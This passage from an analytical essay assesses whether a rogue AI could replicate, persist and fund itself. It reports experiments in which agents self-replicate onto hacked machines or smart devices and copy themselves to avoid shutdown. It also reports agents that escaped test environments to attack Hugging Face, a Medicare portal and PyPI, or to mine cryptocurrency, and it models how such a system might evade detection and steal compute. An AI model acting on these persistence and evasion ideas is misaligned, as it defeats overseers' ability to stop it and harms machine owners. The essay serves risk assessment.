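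These results describe models from early 2025 and are now mainly useful as a baseline. AISI expected later models to score substantially better on the identity check, and Black and colleagues thought the full ability could emerge soon if models improved in their weak areas or had human help.

### Copying onto weakly defended machines

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an American AI security research group, reported a test that combined several of these parts in one sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, an agent had to break into another computer and start a working model there, along with a copy of its own scaffold and instructions. The new copy could then attack another machine. The researchers told the agents which machines to attack, but the agents had to find the weaknesses themselves.

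The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that success rates rose from 6 to 81 percent in a year, with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 achieving the highest rate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that an older Anthropic model, Opus 4, succeeded about 5 percent of the time in May 2025.

Both Opus models installed an open-weight model called Qwen as a stand-in for themselves, because Anthropic does not give its models access to their own weights. Qwen models that copied their own weights succeeded less often. One with 122 billion parameters succeeded in 6 to 19 percent of attempts, and a newer one with 27 billion succeeded in 33 percent, using a single data-centre processor. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which also installed Qwen, succeeded in 33 percent.

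The 81 percent therefore measures how well a strong agent can break in and install a weaker model. If Anthropic cut off the strong agent, only the Qwen copies would remain, and they would continue at Qwen's success rate. The 33 percent result is more relevant for a system that has to survive without its developer.

Palisade also built a simulator that extends the measured speeds and success rates to an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. In the simulation, Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade describes this as an upper limit. A real system would have to find vulnerable machines itself, and those machines would need processors powerful enough to run the model.

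Outside specialists doubted that the results would carry over to well-run networks. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly". He expected the results to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored network would probably look suspicious.

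Copies can make a system harder to remove. In one run, a Qwen agent moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and left a copy in each country. Shutting down a single computer would not be enough to remove such a system, as Euronews noted in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). Anyone who wanted to remove it would have to find every copy and get cooperation in all four countries.

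Palisade's experiment shows how quickly copies can appear, but it did not measure how quickly defenders would remove them, so it gives no estimate of the hazard rate in the earlier model. The agents also did not have to pay for their machines, because they took them over instead of renting them.

### Agents under threat of termination

Palisade instructed its agents to replicate, so its study tested whether they could, not whether they would choose to. Other experiments have put agents under threat of termination.

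Researchers at Fudan University reported in late 2024 that agents built on two open-weight models made running copies of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials, and that such agents could use copying to avoid a shutdown. The essay *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* concludes that the work did not technically meet METR's threshold for ARA, although the system copied its weights and scaffold and adjusted its strategy after errors. Making a copy satisfies one part of the definition of ARA, but a system that only copies itself has no income and no way to replace a machine it loses.

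*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) examined whether AI agents copy themselves without being told to. The agents were given realistic work, such as balancing the load on a running service, and put under pressures that included the threat of termination. The study measured how often they made more copies than the work required. Under such pressure, more than half of the 21 models tested exceeded the study's own risk threshold.

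These experiments make it less safe to assume that a system able to survive would have no inclination to. In other research, models had tried to disable oversight or remove their own weights. AISI similarly suggested from this research that the main barrier to such behaviour outside the laboratory may be a lack of ability rather than of motivation.

To stay in operation, an AI agent must be able to do so as well as inclined to. If it makes spare copies of itself on its operator's machines, the operator can shut them down.

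### Anthropic's test on small devices

An AI system could look for machines that people monitor less closely than company servers. Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic studied household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026). In experiments that tested only installation, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware, which suggests that unfamiliar machines are no longer much of an obstacle.

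Completing the whole sequence was harder. Zhou and Freeman used eight simulated Android devices, and an agent had to spread from one to the next and install a working model on each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*.

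In this test, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about one ninetieth as many parameters, instead of copying itself. Geo News had described models copying themselves across a simplified network, but GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices. None of the other open-weight models tested could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed the work. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help, but they could not make good use of it.

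The models capable of the whole process were therefore too large to run on the devices. A system could not survive on such devices by using GLM-5.2 as the test did, because defenders could shut down the server running GLM-5.2. The remaining copies would be Llama models, which could not continue to spread.

The researchers left a connection to each device open without a password, which also made the conditions favourable. Saxton (2026) reports in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they therefore regard the results as an upper bound and say, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*, found the results unsurprising and in line with similar work, but cautioned that nobody had verified them independently.

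Saxton tried an even smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, at home on a cheap computer that controls some of his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's trial proves little about small models in general, but it illustrates a problem for a system whose work nobody checks, because a model that treats a failed repair as complete will not try again.

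Speed is another obstacle. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model across fifteen linked television boxes, which cost about 55 dollars each, and it produced 0.39 tokens a second, or about 34,000 a day. From the speeds they measured, they estimated that this model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on a new device, and that a 9-billion-parameter model would need 28 to 51 hours. Conventional malware can start running within seconds.

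Slow copying matters because a group of copies lasts only if it replaces its members at least as fast as it loses them. Suppose a copy spends all its time setting up successors and each attempt takes 150 hours. If every attempt succeeds, the group grows only if copies last longer than about six days on average. If one attempt in three succeeds, the rate for the best of the self-copying models in Palisade's test, they must last longer than about 19 days. The 150 hours and the one-in-three rate come from different experiments, so this calculation is only illustrative.

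At the earlier hazard rate of 2 percent a week, a copy lasts 50 weeks on average, and this group would grow easily. But if each copy runs across fifteen boxes and stops if any of them is lost, a hazard rate of 2 percent a week for each box gives the copy a rate of 30 percent a week and an average lifetime of about 23 days. The group would then barely replace itself. It could do better by learning to replace a lost box without starting over, which is one reason repair and recovery matter as much as copying.

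Zhou and Freeman project that small models could match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. The projection relies on past gains in a general index of AI capability, so it assumes that skill at replication will improve along with general ability. Better models would make fewer mistakes and might need fewer tokens, but they would not by themselves make the machines faster or add the security that the test left out.

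### Why a time horizon is not a survival time

METR's time horizon has grown quickly, but it measures the length, in human working time, of the tasks an agent can complete, not how long the agent can survive. METR times skilled people as they complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent on the tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50 percent.

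METR's time horizon is based on how long a task takes a person, so an agent's horizon would be the same whether it finished a four-hour task in twenty minutes or took all day. The tasks also have a definite end, whereas a system trying to survive has to keep identifying and doing new jobs indefinitely. METR also provides a working computer that nobody is trying to take away.

We can predict little about a system's survival from its horizon alone. Suppose a system needs one repair a week to stay in operation, and each repair would take a person an hour. If the system has a one-hour horizon, it succeeds in half of its attempts. If a failed repair ends the run, its chance of lasting ten weeks is about one in a thousand. If it can instead make up to ten independent attempts at each repair, it has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through a week and about a 95 percent chance of lasting a year.

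The second figure is probably too optimistic. As Zhao pointed out, some tasks are harder than others of the same length, so a system that fails a repair once may well fail it again. Even so, systems with the same one-hour horizon could survive for very different lengths of time, depending on how many mistakes they can recover from, which the horizon does not measure.

A system with a longer time horizon can make harder repairs, which helps it stay in operation. But estimating how many weeks it would survive also requires knowing how often things break, whether failures are reversible, and how hard people are trying to remove it.

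### How far the tests have moved

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, judged that sustained autonomous operation was not yet feasible. It appeared early that year, before Palisade's and Anthropic's experiments.

Those experiments have weakened the case that installation is a barrier. Agents can now set up models on many kinds of hardware, and the strongest can break into deliberately vulnerable machines and install a working copy most of the time. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 also showed that agents could break into real computers.

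The later results give much less reason to revise the judgement about the other demands. Palisade's agents hijacked machines instead of paying for them, so their success does not show that a system could pass the identity checks that the models in RepliBench failed. Neither experiment required a system to withstand attempts to remove it, or to keep itself running through weeks of software updates, failed hardware and accumulating mistakes.

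The judgement remains reasonable for a system that has to find its own machines and keep them against determined opposition. It is less certain for a system on a neglected machine, where an open-weight model might need little more than electricity and a program to restart it. The survival premise could already be true for such a system, but its survival would depend less on its own skill than on how long it went unnoticed.

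## How long do intrusions and unauthorised agents go unnoticed?

Three durations matter for a program that people may find and remove: its total running time, its dwell time, which is how long it runs before anybody discovers it, and how long it survives after discovery. If a program starts on 1 January, is discovered on 1 March and is removed on 1 April, its dwell time is two months, it survives for one month after discovery, and its running time is three months.

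Suppose the program ran for a single day and the owner found its traces two months later. People might still report that it "went unnoticed for two months", but only the traces lasted that long. Several of the AI incidents of 2026 were like this, so the date a company learned of an incident is weak evidence of how long an agent can last.

### The attack on Hugging Face, day by day

The attack on Hugging Face has the fullest public record. It began in a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in which the agents initially had no direct internet access.

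- **Late May:** A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, according to OpenAI.
- **5 July:** OpenAI's security staff detected an incident. They removed exposed credentials, among other measures, and the evaluations resumed. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board.
- **9 July:** The agents took the first action that Hugging Face could later recover from its records, at 02:28 UTC, as Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, recounts.
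- **11 July:** They entered the systems on which Hugging Face runs its service.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cut off their access.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **19 July:** OpenAI identified an attack on its own systems and began to revoke credentials, according to Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.
- **20 July:** OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help in revoking the Hugging Face credentials it had found in its investigation, heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

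The recorded campaign against Hugging Face lasted about four days, and the agents spent about two of those in its main systems before they lost access. Another week passed before OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

OpenAI took much longer to understand what was happening on its own machines. Somebody first saw part of what the agents were doing in late May, about seven weeks before the discovery of 20 July. The hazard rate includes only systems that people find and stop, so the May sighting doesn't count, because nobody understood it and it didn't lead anyone to stop the agents.

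The agents also kept working after Hugging Face had shut them out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 19 July they identified a newly disclosed weakness in a machine underlying their test environment. They could do this because they were still running on OpenAI's hardware. Outside researchers have checked only part of these events. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to examine 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the weeks when OpenAI saw warning signs but did not understand them.

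### Incidents that ended before anybody found them

In another incident, an agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI learned of it in August, at least six weeks later. This delay does not show how long the agent was active.

Anthropic's incidents show the difference more clearly because their running times are public. Anthropic has described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computers during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the cases on 30 July, after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of what models wrote and did. The earliest of the three dated from April. The scan had missed some transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic reviewed those in August and found a fourth case, from January.

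The January case therefore went undiscovered for about seven months. The four cases comprised seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours, so for nearly all of those seven months no agent was running and there was only a transcript in storage. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal evidence, so the delay reflects how people searched.

The seven runs give a little information about the hazard rate. They lasted between 70 and 238 hours in total, and Anthropic discovered them only afterwards. If its monitoring at the time would have caught such an agent after 80 hours on average, there would still have been a 5 to 42 percent chance that all seven runs finished undetected, depending on their total length. The incidents are therefore compatible with an average lifetime of a few days, so they are not evidence that an agent could last for months.

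In one of the runs, the risk of detection was much higher in a public place that specialists watch closely than inside the developer's own test. Claude Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, probably all run by security companies that scan new uploads, and PyPI removed it within an hour. The session continued until it timed out, and Anthropic knew nothing of it until the later scan.

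### What a search of 481 million transcripts could find

After discovering the January case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and others from training and many other evaluations. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 percent, that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or greater severity.

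This is good evidence that such cases are rare in the records Anthropic searched, but weaker evidence that there are none. A search that catches 80 percent of serious cases would find all four known ones about 41 percent of the time, and a search that catches only half would do so about 6 percent of the time. The four are also an easy test, since earlier and smaller searches had already found them. Automated review can also miss a serious case. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident.

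The search could not have found misconduct that left no sign of internet access, and its result does not rule out less serious cases. The most important limit for the question of persistence is that a transcript exists only when someone's software records the model. If a thief had copied a model's weights, or a stranger had left an open-weight model running on a spare computer, Anthropic would have had no transcript to search. The result therefore describes what happened during testing and training, and does not measure what happens on systems that run elsewhere.

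### Dwell times of human intruders

Records of human intruders cover far more cases. Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, bases its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) on the targeted attacks it investigated in 2025. The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, an espionage backdoor, lasted 393 days on average.

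If we assume a constant hazard rate h, we can calculate it from the median. Half of all intrusions end within the median time m, so exp(−hm) = 1/2 and h = ln 2/m. For a median of 14 days, h is about 0.69/2, or 0.35 a week. An intruder who is still undiscovered then has about a 29 percent chance of being discovered within the next week. For BRICKSTORM the published figure is a mean, so the constant hazard rate is 1 divided by that mean.

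| Intrusions in 2025 | Dwell time | Hazard rate per week | Chance of lasting 100 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of Mandiant's cases | Median of 14 days | 0.35 | About one in a quadrillion |
| Espionage, or North Korean IT workers | Median of 122 days | 0.040 | 2% |
| BRICKSTORM | Mean of 393 days | 0.018 | 17% |

The earlier model's invented hazard rate of 2 percent a week is close to that of BRICKSTORM, so its slow learner was about as well protected from discovery as some of the most durable intrusions that Mandiant investigates. At the rate for a typical intrusion, the slow learner would have no realistic chance of lasting the 100 weeks it needed.

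However, no single rate fits all of these cases. With a constant rate and a median of 14 days, only about one intrusion in 420 would last longer than 122 days, yet half of the espionage cases did. Espionage groups were not rare, making up 16 percent of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed in 2025. The overall median combines intruders who face very different risks of detection, just as the earlier example combined monitored and neglected machines.

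More seriously, Mandiant cannot count intrusions that nobody ever finds. Suppose people eventually find 60 of every 100 intrusions, at a constant rate and after a median of two weeks, and never find the other 40. Finding half of all 100 then takes a little over five weeks. If people never find more than half, the true median does not exist, however short the published one is.

Attackers' own announcements also shorten the published figure. In 14 percent of Mandiant's investigations, the victim first heard of the break-in from the attacker. The share was 44 percent in ransomware cases, because extortionists have to make contact to get paid. An AI system that needed time to learn would have no such reason to reveal itself. But a company whose security software stops an intruder within minutes is unlikely to hire investigators, so the figure probably also leaves out the quickest discoveries.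 Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out. I would treat 0.35 a week as a fair estimate for intruders who are active and careless about being discovered, and as too high for quiet ones.

### Two botnets that outlived their discovery

When one organisation controls the machines, an intrusion ends quickly once it is discovered. A botnet lasts much longer after discovery, because the infected machines belong to millions of people.

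Conficker, a worm that infected Windows computers, appeared in November 2008. Estimates of its size in January 2009 ranged from almost 9 million to 15 million machines. A coalition of companies and researchers took over or blocked the web addresses through which its makers sent instructions, and by the end of 2009 the makers had lost control of most of the infected machines. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the infection using records of machines still trying to reach those addresses. The number of infected machines kept growing until about the end of 2010. It then fell by about 0.9 percent a week in the median country, or 37 percent a year, and nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the takeover.

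The decline was consistent with a constant hazard rate. At 0.9 percent a week, an infection has a 41 percent chance of lasting another 100 weeks. The weekly rate is a net figure because some machines caught the worm again after their owners had cleaned them, so the chance of any single infection being removed was probably somewhat higher.

Conficker lasted because hardly anybody was trying to remove it. Asghari and colleagues found that national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect, and they suggest that some internet providers saw little point in removing a worm that no longer received commands. People would have more reason to act against an AI system that was earning money or attacking other computers.

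Researchers noticed the Kimwolf botnet within weeks of its emergence in October 2025, because late that month it briefly topped a global ranking of web domains, according to CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say*. It grew out of an older botnet and by January 2026 had spread to more than 2 million devices, many of them Android television boxes, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a security news site. Its operators used it for enormous attacks that flooded websites with traffic.

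Another twenty weeks or so passed before the United States, Canada and Germany moved against Kimwolf and three other botnets on 19 March 2026. Together the four had hijacked more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). KrebsOnSecurity reported that Canadian police arrested the alleged operator in May. A new version of Kimwolf had been active since February and was still running months after the takedown. Researchers don't know whether the same people made it.

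Kimwolf therefore had a short dwell time but kept operating long after it was discovered. People rewrote it, whereas a system without human support would have to rewrite itself.

Having many copies helps a botnet survive as much as neglect does. If a million copies each faced the hazard rate of a typical intrusion, 0.35 a week, independently of one another and without making new copies, only one would be left after about 40 weeks. Assuming independence favours the botnet, because a single takedown can cut off many copies at once, as the coalition against Conficker did.

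### What would make an AI system easier or harder to find

An AI system differs from these programs in ways that mostly raise its hazard rate. The first is size. The longest intrusions in Mandiant's records were on network equipment such as routers. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) notes that these devices have little storage and cannot run ordinary security tools. They can hold a small backdoor but not a capable model, so BRICKSTORM's 393 days are a poor guide to how long such a model could stay on one machine.

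A working model also keeps processors busy, uses electricity and, on a rented machine, runs up a bill that somebody may question. Conficker used almost no computing power on the machines it infected, which is one reason their owners could ignore it for years.

Activity on other people's networks adds to the risk of detection. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions in five days, most of which failed. If each action had a one in ten thousand chance of alerting somebody (an invented figure), the agents would have had about a 17 percent chance of completing them all unnoticed. An agent that works faster than a human intruder may therefore be detected sooner. Hugging Face pointed to an opposing effect, since agents also produce far more evidence for defenders to interpret.

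Other features could lower the hazard rate. A small, mostly idle model on a machine that nobody maintains would be more like Conficker than like the agents of July 2026. A system that misused access its owner had given it might last longer than one that broke in, as the 122-day median for North Korean IT workers suggests. Many companies now run AI models for ordinary purposes, so heavy computation is a less distinctive sign than it once was.

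Finally, a system with no human operator leaves the police nobody to arrest, though it also has nobody to rebuild it after a takedown.

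## What money and computing power could a hidden system gather?

A hidden system needs a processor and electricity. It can pay for them from its own income or run on machines that other people pay for. It gains resources by running longer only if its income or those machines provide more than it needs to stay in operation.

### Breaking even

A copy breaks even when its income covers its computing costs. Suppose a copy earns 20 cents an hour more than it spends, and installing another copy costs 100 dollars. It can pay for the second copy after 500 hours, or about three weeks. If every new copy does equally well, the group doubles every three weeks and passes 1,000 copies in about seven months. If the copy instead loses 10 cents an hour and has 50 dollars in reserve, it runs out of money after 500 hours.

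The two cases differ by only 30 cents an hour, so a modest change in prices could turn growth into failure. The profitable copy also has to last long enough to pay for a successor. At the hazard rate of 2 percent a week from the earlier examples, it would last 50 weeks on average and make a profit of 1,680 dollars, enough for 16 successors. At 0.35 a week, the rate for a typical intrusion in Mandiant's records, it would last about 20 days and make 96 dollars. That is slightly less than one successor costs, so the group would shrink even though its copies were earning more than they spent.

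A copy can also run out of money even if its average income covers its costs. Suppose it spends 10 dollars a week, has 50 dollars in reserve, and has a 20 percent chance each week of landing a job worth 60 dollars. Its average surplus is 2 dollars a week, but it has about a one in three chance of finding no work in the five weeks its reserve lasts. Copies could pool their money to reduce this risk, but somebody might then be able to freeze all of it at once.

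Reported running costs for AI agents range from about 1 to 22 dollars an hour. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that costs about a dollar an hour in some configurations. In Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026), sixteen agents ran up about 20,000 dollars in fees over two weeks, or 3.70 dollars an hour each if they all worked around the clock. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a project in which Claude agents did research on AI alignment for 22 dollars an hour each, including the cost of training small models. A copy running around the clock would have to earn about 170 dollars a week to cover the lowest of these costs and about 3,700 dollars to cover the highest.

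### What agents have earned

Anthropic let Claude manage an automated shop in its office for about a month in Project Vend, which it described in June 2025. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold some goods for less than they cost. It did better in a later phase, with newer models and better tools for tracking costs. In both phases, however, a company provided Claude with premises and a ready supply of customers, so even a healthy profit would be weak evidence that a system could make money if it had to find both itself.

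In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether agents can support themselves. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents had memory, tools and a means of payment, but no assigned task. Every call to a language model drew on a budget, and an agent that exhausted its budget counted as dead.

The agents started with a fixed balance of 600 dollars, and none earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of 15 dollars a day. On day 85, a stranger paid 5 dollars for a book of essays one agent had compiled and put on sale. This was the first income any of them had earned independently, and it would have covered eight hours of the allowance.

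Early on, the software woke one of the agents every five minutes, and the few cents it spent each time before going back to sleep used up most of its daily budget. Websites also required phone verification or blocked the agents' attempts to sell things. Another agent accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender, so an agent with money may also lose it to fraud.

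The agents had a lot of human help. The researchers created accounts for them, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. They also removed a standard instruction telling the agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that can solve a problem it is given is much weaker at finding the problems it needs to solve to survive.

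Such agents could probably earn more than five dollars. One of them composed more than a thousand pieces of music, which a system focused on profit would not have spent its budget on. The researchers also kept changing the software, so the deployment was not a controlled measurement. Still, these six agents did not break even, although they had an internet connection, a wallet, a reason to earn and help from people.

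### The self-sovereign agent

In their April 2026 proposal, Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that pays for its own operation and doesn't need people to stay involved. It must work without supervision, acquire and spend its own resources, move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapt when conditions change.

One classification has four levels of independence for AI agents. At Level 1, a human sponsor pays for the agent and can stop it easily. A Level 2 agent covers its own costs but depends on one host, which can still switch it off. A Level 3 agent can replace lost copies of itself, and a Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies and code.

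The condition for Level 2 is that expected revenue at least equals operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

Here E[R] is expected revenue over some period, and the costs are those of running the model, using outside services, renting machines, making payments and repeating failed work. The last item matters because an agent also pays for failed attempts. If a job costs 2 dollars to attempt and one attempt in ten succeeds, each success costs 20 dollars on average.

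Level 3 requires the group to start new copies faster than people take old ones down. The profitable copies that lasted only 480 hours narrowly failed to meet this condition.

Qu and colleagues also consider who would own the money. Each copy might keep its own earnings, all the copies might share a wallet with the developer, or each might pay the developer a share of its surplus. They expect arrangements that benefit the developer to appear first, since these give someone a reason to launch such an agent. With a shared wallet, the developer could also stop the agents from growing by withdrawing the money.

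The proposal defines these conditions but does not present an agent that meets them. Its case for feasibility is that the parts already exist, including digital wallets, rented computing power and agents that do paid work. For income, it cites an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about 200 dollars in a week. At a dollar an hour, a week of computing would cost 168 dollars, leaving about 32 dollars, or 19 cents an hour. That nearly matches the surplus in the invented example, but the income and the cost come from different systems, and one good week doesn't establish a steady income.

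The proposal also cites contrary evidence. In 2025, the best agents completed about 2.5 percent of the work to a professional standard on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects. Newer agents probably do better. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long periods, and that researchers lack benchmarks that measure income and cost together. Their conclusion that self-sovereign agents are possible in the near term therefore depends on a forecast that the parts will work together reliably.

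### Two million television boxes

A system that runs on other people's devices avoids most of these costs, but the devices it can most easily get may be worth very little. In the October 2026 study that included their replication test, Zhou and Freeman estimated the computing power that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with about two million devices, could supply. If each instance of Google's Gemma 4 26B, the small open-weight model they had run, needed fifteen television boxes, such a botnet could host about 133,000 instances.

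If each group of fifteen television boxes ran at the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second, the whole network would produce about 52,000 tokens a second. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers equated this to roughly the capacity of 40 H100s, processors common in AI data centres. Each H100 would therefore match about 50,000 boxes.

A one-gigawatt data centre, a size companies were building in 2026, could run roughly 700,000 H100s if each needed 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. That is more than 17,000 times the botnet's capacity, which is one reason critics doubt that an escaped system could keep up with the leading laboratories.

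Hobbyist builds show that the poor performance comes from the devices rather than the model. Tom's Hardware's *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* reports that Gemma 4 26B ran at more than 70 tokens a second on two used data-centre processors. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s* reports that a private owner ran a much larger open-weight model at up to 184 tokens a second.

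| Hardware | Model | Approximate price of the hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen television boxes | Gemma 4 26B | 825 dollars | 0.39 |
| A computer with two used V100 processors | Gemma 4 26B | 820 dollars, without memory, storage or cooling | More than 70 |
| A server with twelve used V100 processors | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 9,450 dollars | Up to 184, when writing code |

Used processors provide roughly 180 times the speed of television boxes for about the same money, so only somebody who pays nothing for the boxes would choose them. More capable models would also be harder to hide on such devices. Kimi K3, one of the leading open-weight models, takes up about 1.56 terabytes as released, according to Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber’s second-gen Optane build uses two RTX 3090s*. Its weights alone would fill the entire memory of about 390 boxes with 4 gigabytes each.

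Installation is also slow. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, even at 28 hours per device, the shortest estimated set-up time.

The task is less hopeless than that total makes it sound, because the copies would work in parallel. If each instance of Gemma set up another in the 71 to 150 hours estimated for that model, and none failed, one instance would become 133,000 after about 17 doublings, which would take between seven and fifteen weeks. During that time, the instances would have to use all their output for copying, so they could not do paid work or practise anything else.

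The estimate of 40 H100s is an upper limit for this kind of network. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, puts it at "at most" about 40. The fifteen boxes in the test also shared a local network, and boxes in different homes would exchange data more slowly. However, Anthropic notes that a real system could take over a mixture of devices, including better ones. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* mentions newer security cameras and video-conferencing equipment with built-in AI chips.

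The processors in such a botnet are worth little. If an H100 rents for 2.50 dollars an hour, 40 of them would bring in roughly 876,000 dollars a year, or 44 cents for each infected device. This may be why human criminals have used such boxes mainly for their internet connections, to flood websites with traffic or relay other people's data. An AI system might do the same, but it would then be earning money from crime, which attracts attention.

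### Running a model and training one

The comparison with 40 H100s applies only to running a model. Scattered devices are far less suited to training, which a system would need to do to change its own weights or produce a successor.

When many people use a model, each request is independent, so distant sites can share the work. ITmedia's *「GPUが余っている。だが遅い」はなぜ起こる？*, a Japanese news report from 2026, describes a Google test of this with about 17,000 machines in the eastern and western United States and Europe. Going from one cluster to three multiplied the requests handled per second by about 2.9. Routing requests between regions reduced output by less than 1 percent. If one site had failed, the others could have kept running.

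Training proceeds in steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. In the usual method, each group of processors calculates from its own batch of examples how the weights should change, and the groups combine their results before the next step begins. A slow or missing device can delay the rest, and the groups must exchange more data when the model is larger. Data centres therefore join their processors with very fast connections, which home internet cannot match. Researchers have found ways to exchange results less often, but each group still needs enough memory for its part of the work.

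Training a model takes much more memory than running it. A common training method needs about 16 bytes for each weight, because it stores the weight, the latest correction and a record of earlier corrections. A model with 26 billion weights would therefore need about 416 gigabytes, not counting space for the training examples. That would fill the memory of more than 100 television boxes with 4 gigabytes each, compared with fifteen for running the same model.

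Even if the botnet could avoid all these losses, it would be too slow to train a leading model. California's 2025 law treats a model as a frontier model if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 40 H100s would need about 200 years to complete a training run of that size, while the gigawatt data centre would need about four days.

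Retraining a small model is far cheaper. The alignment project in Import AI cost about 18,000 dollars for 800 hours of agents' work, including experiments on models with 4 billion weights or fewer. A hundred copies that each made 20 cents an hour could save that much in a little over five weeks, then rent fast, closely connected processors for a short time. Money is therefore more useful for training than a large collection of weak devices, but to spend it the system must become a customer of someone who owns better ones.

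### Stolen computing power

People who worry about stolen resources point out that defenders, not intruders, pay for hardware and electricity. If the owner covers all the costs, a copy of the AI can treat almost any income as surplus. The owner of a television box may never notice, since an extra 5 watts around the clock adds about 7 dollars to a year's electricity bill at 16 cents per kilowatt-hour. Import AI (2025) goes further, suggesting that self-replicating AI would have to live as a parasite on its host machines because language models need so much computing power.

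There is a small precedent for an agent taking computing power without permission. Live Science reports on a December 2025 study in which researchers linked with the Chinese company Alibaba said that an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. This shows that an agent can use someone else's processors for its own purposes, but not that it could have continued once the owner knew.

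The opposing argument is that owners have reason to guard valuable computing power. At 2.50 dollars an hour for each processor, a hijacked server with eight H100s loses its owner 14,400 dollars a month in rent, which is good reason to investigate why it is busy. Copying a model onto new machines also creates noticeable traffic, and TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that a hidden system would have to replicate more slowly to avoid detection, which favours the defenders.

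An invented example shows how this could limit theft. Suppose a copy takes v dollars' worth of computing power a week from one owner, and its hazard rate is 0.02 + 0.001v a week. The average total it took before somebody stopped it would be about 330 dollars at 10 dollars a week, 830 dollars at 100 dollars a week, and 980 dollars at 1,000 dollars a week. However quickly it stole, the average total from one owner would stay below 1,000 dollars. The system could gather more by spreading to other owners, so its total would depend on how fast it found new machines and how well their owners shared warnings.

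A hidden system could avoid the problem of weak devices by stealing access to a commercial model. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that copy only their instructions and memory, which amount to about 50 kilobytes of text. Such an agent could run on a very modest machine while using a leading model elsewhere. Anthropic's study also considers systems that steal people's credentials for AI services, and it mentions a model that tricks people out of computing credits, as quoted in Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. But such access would last only until the customer questioned the bill or the company noticed the misuse.

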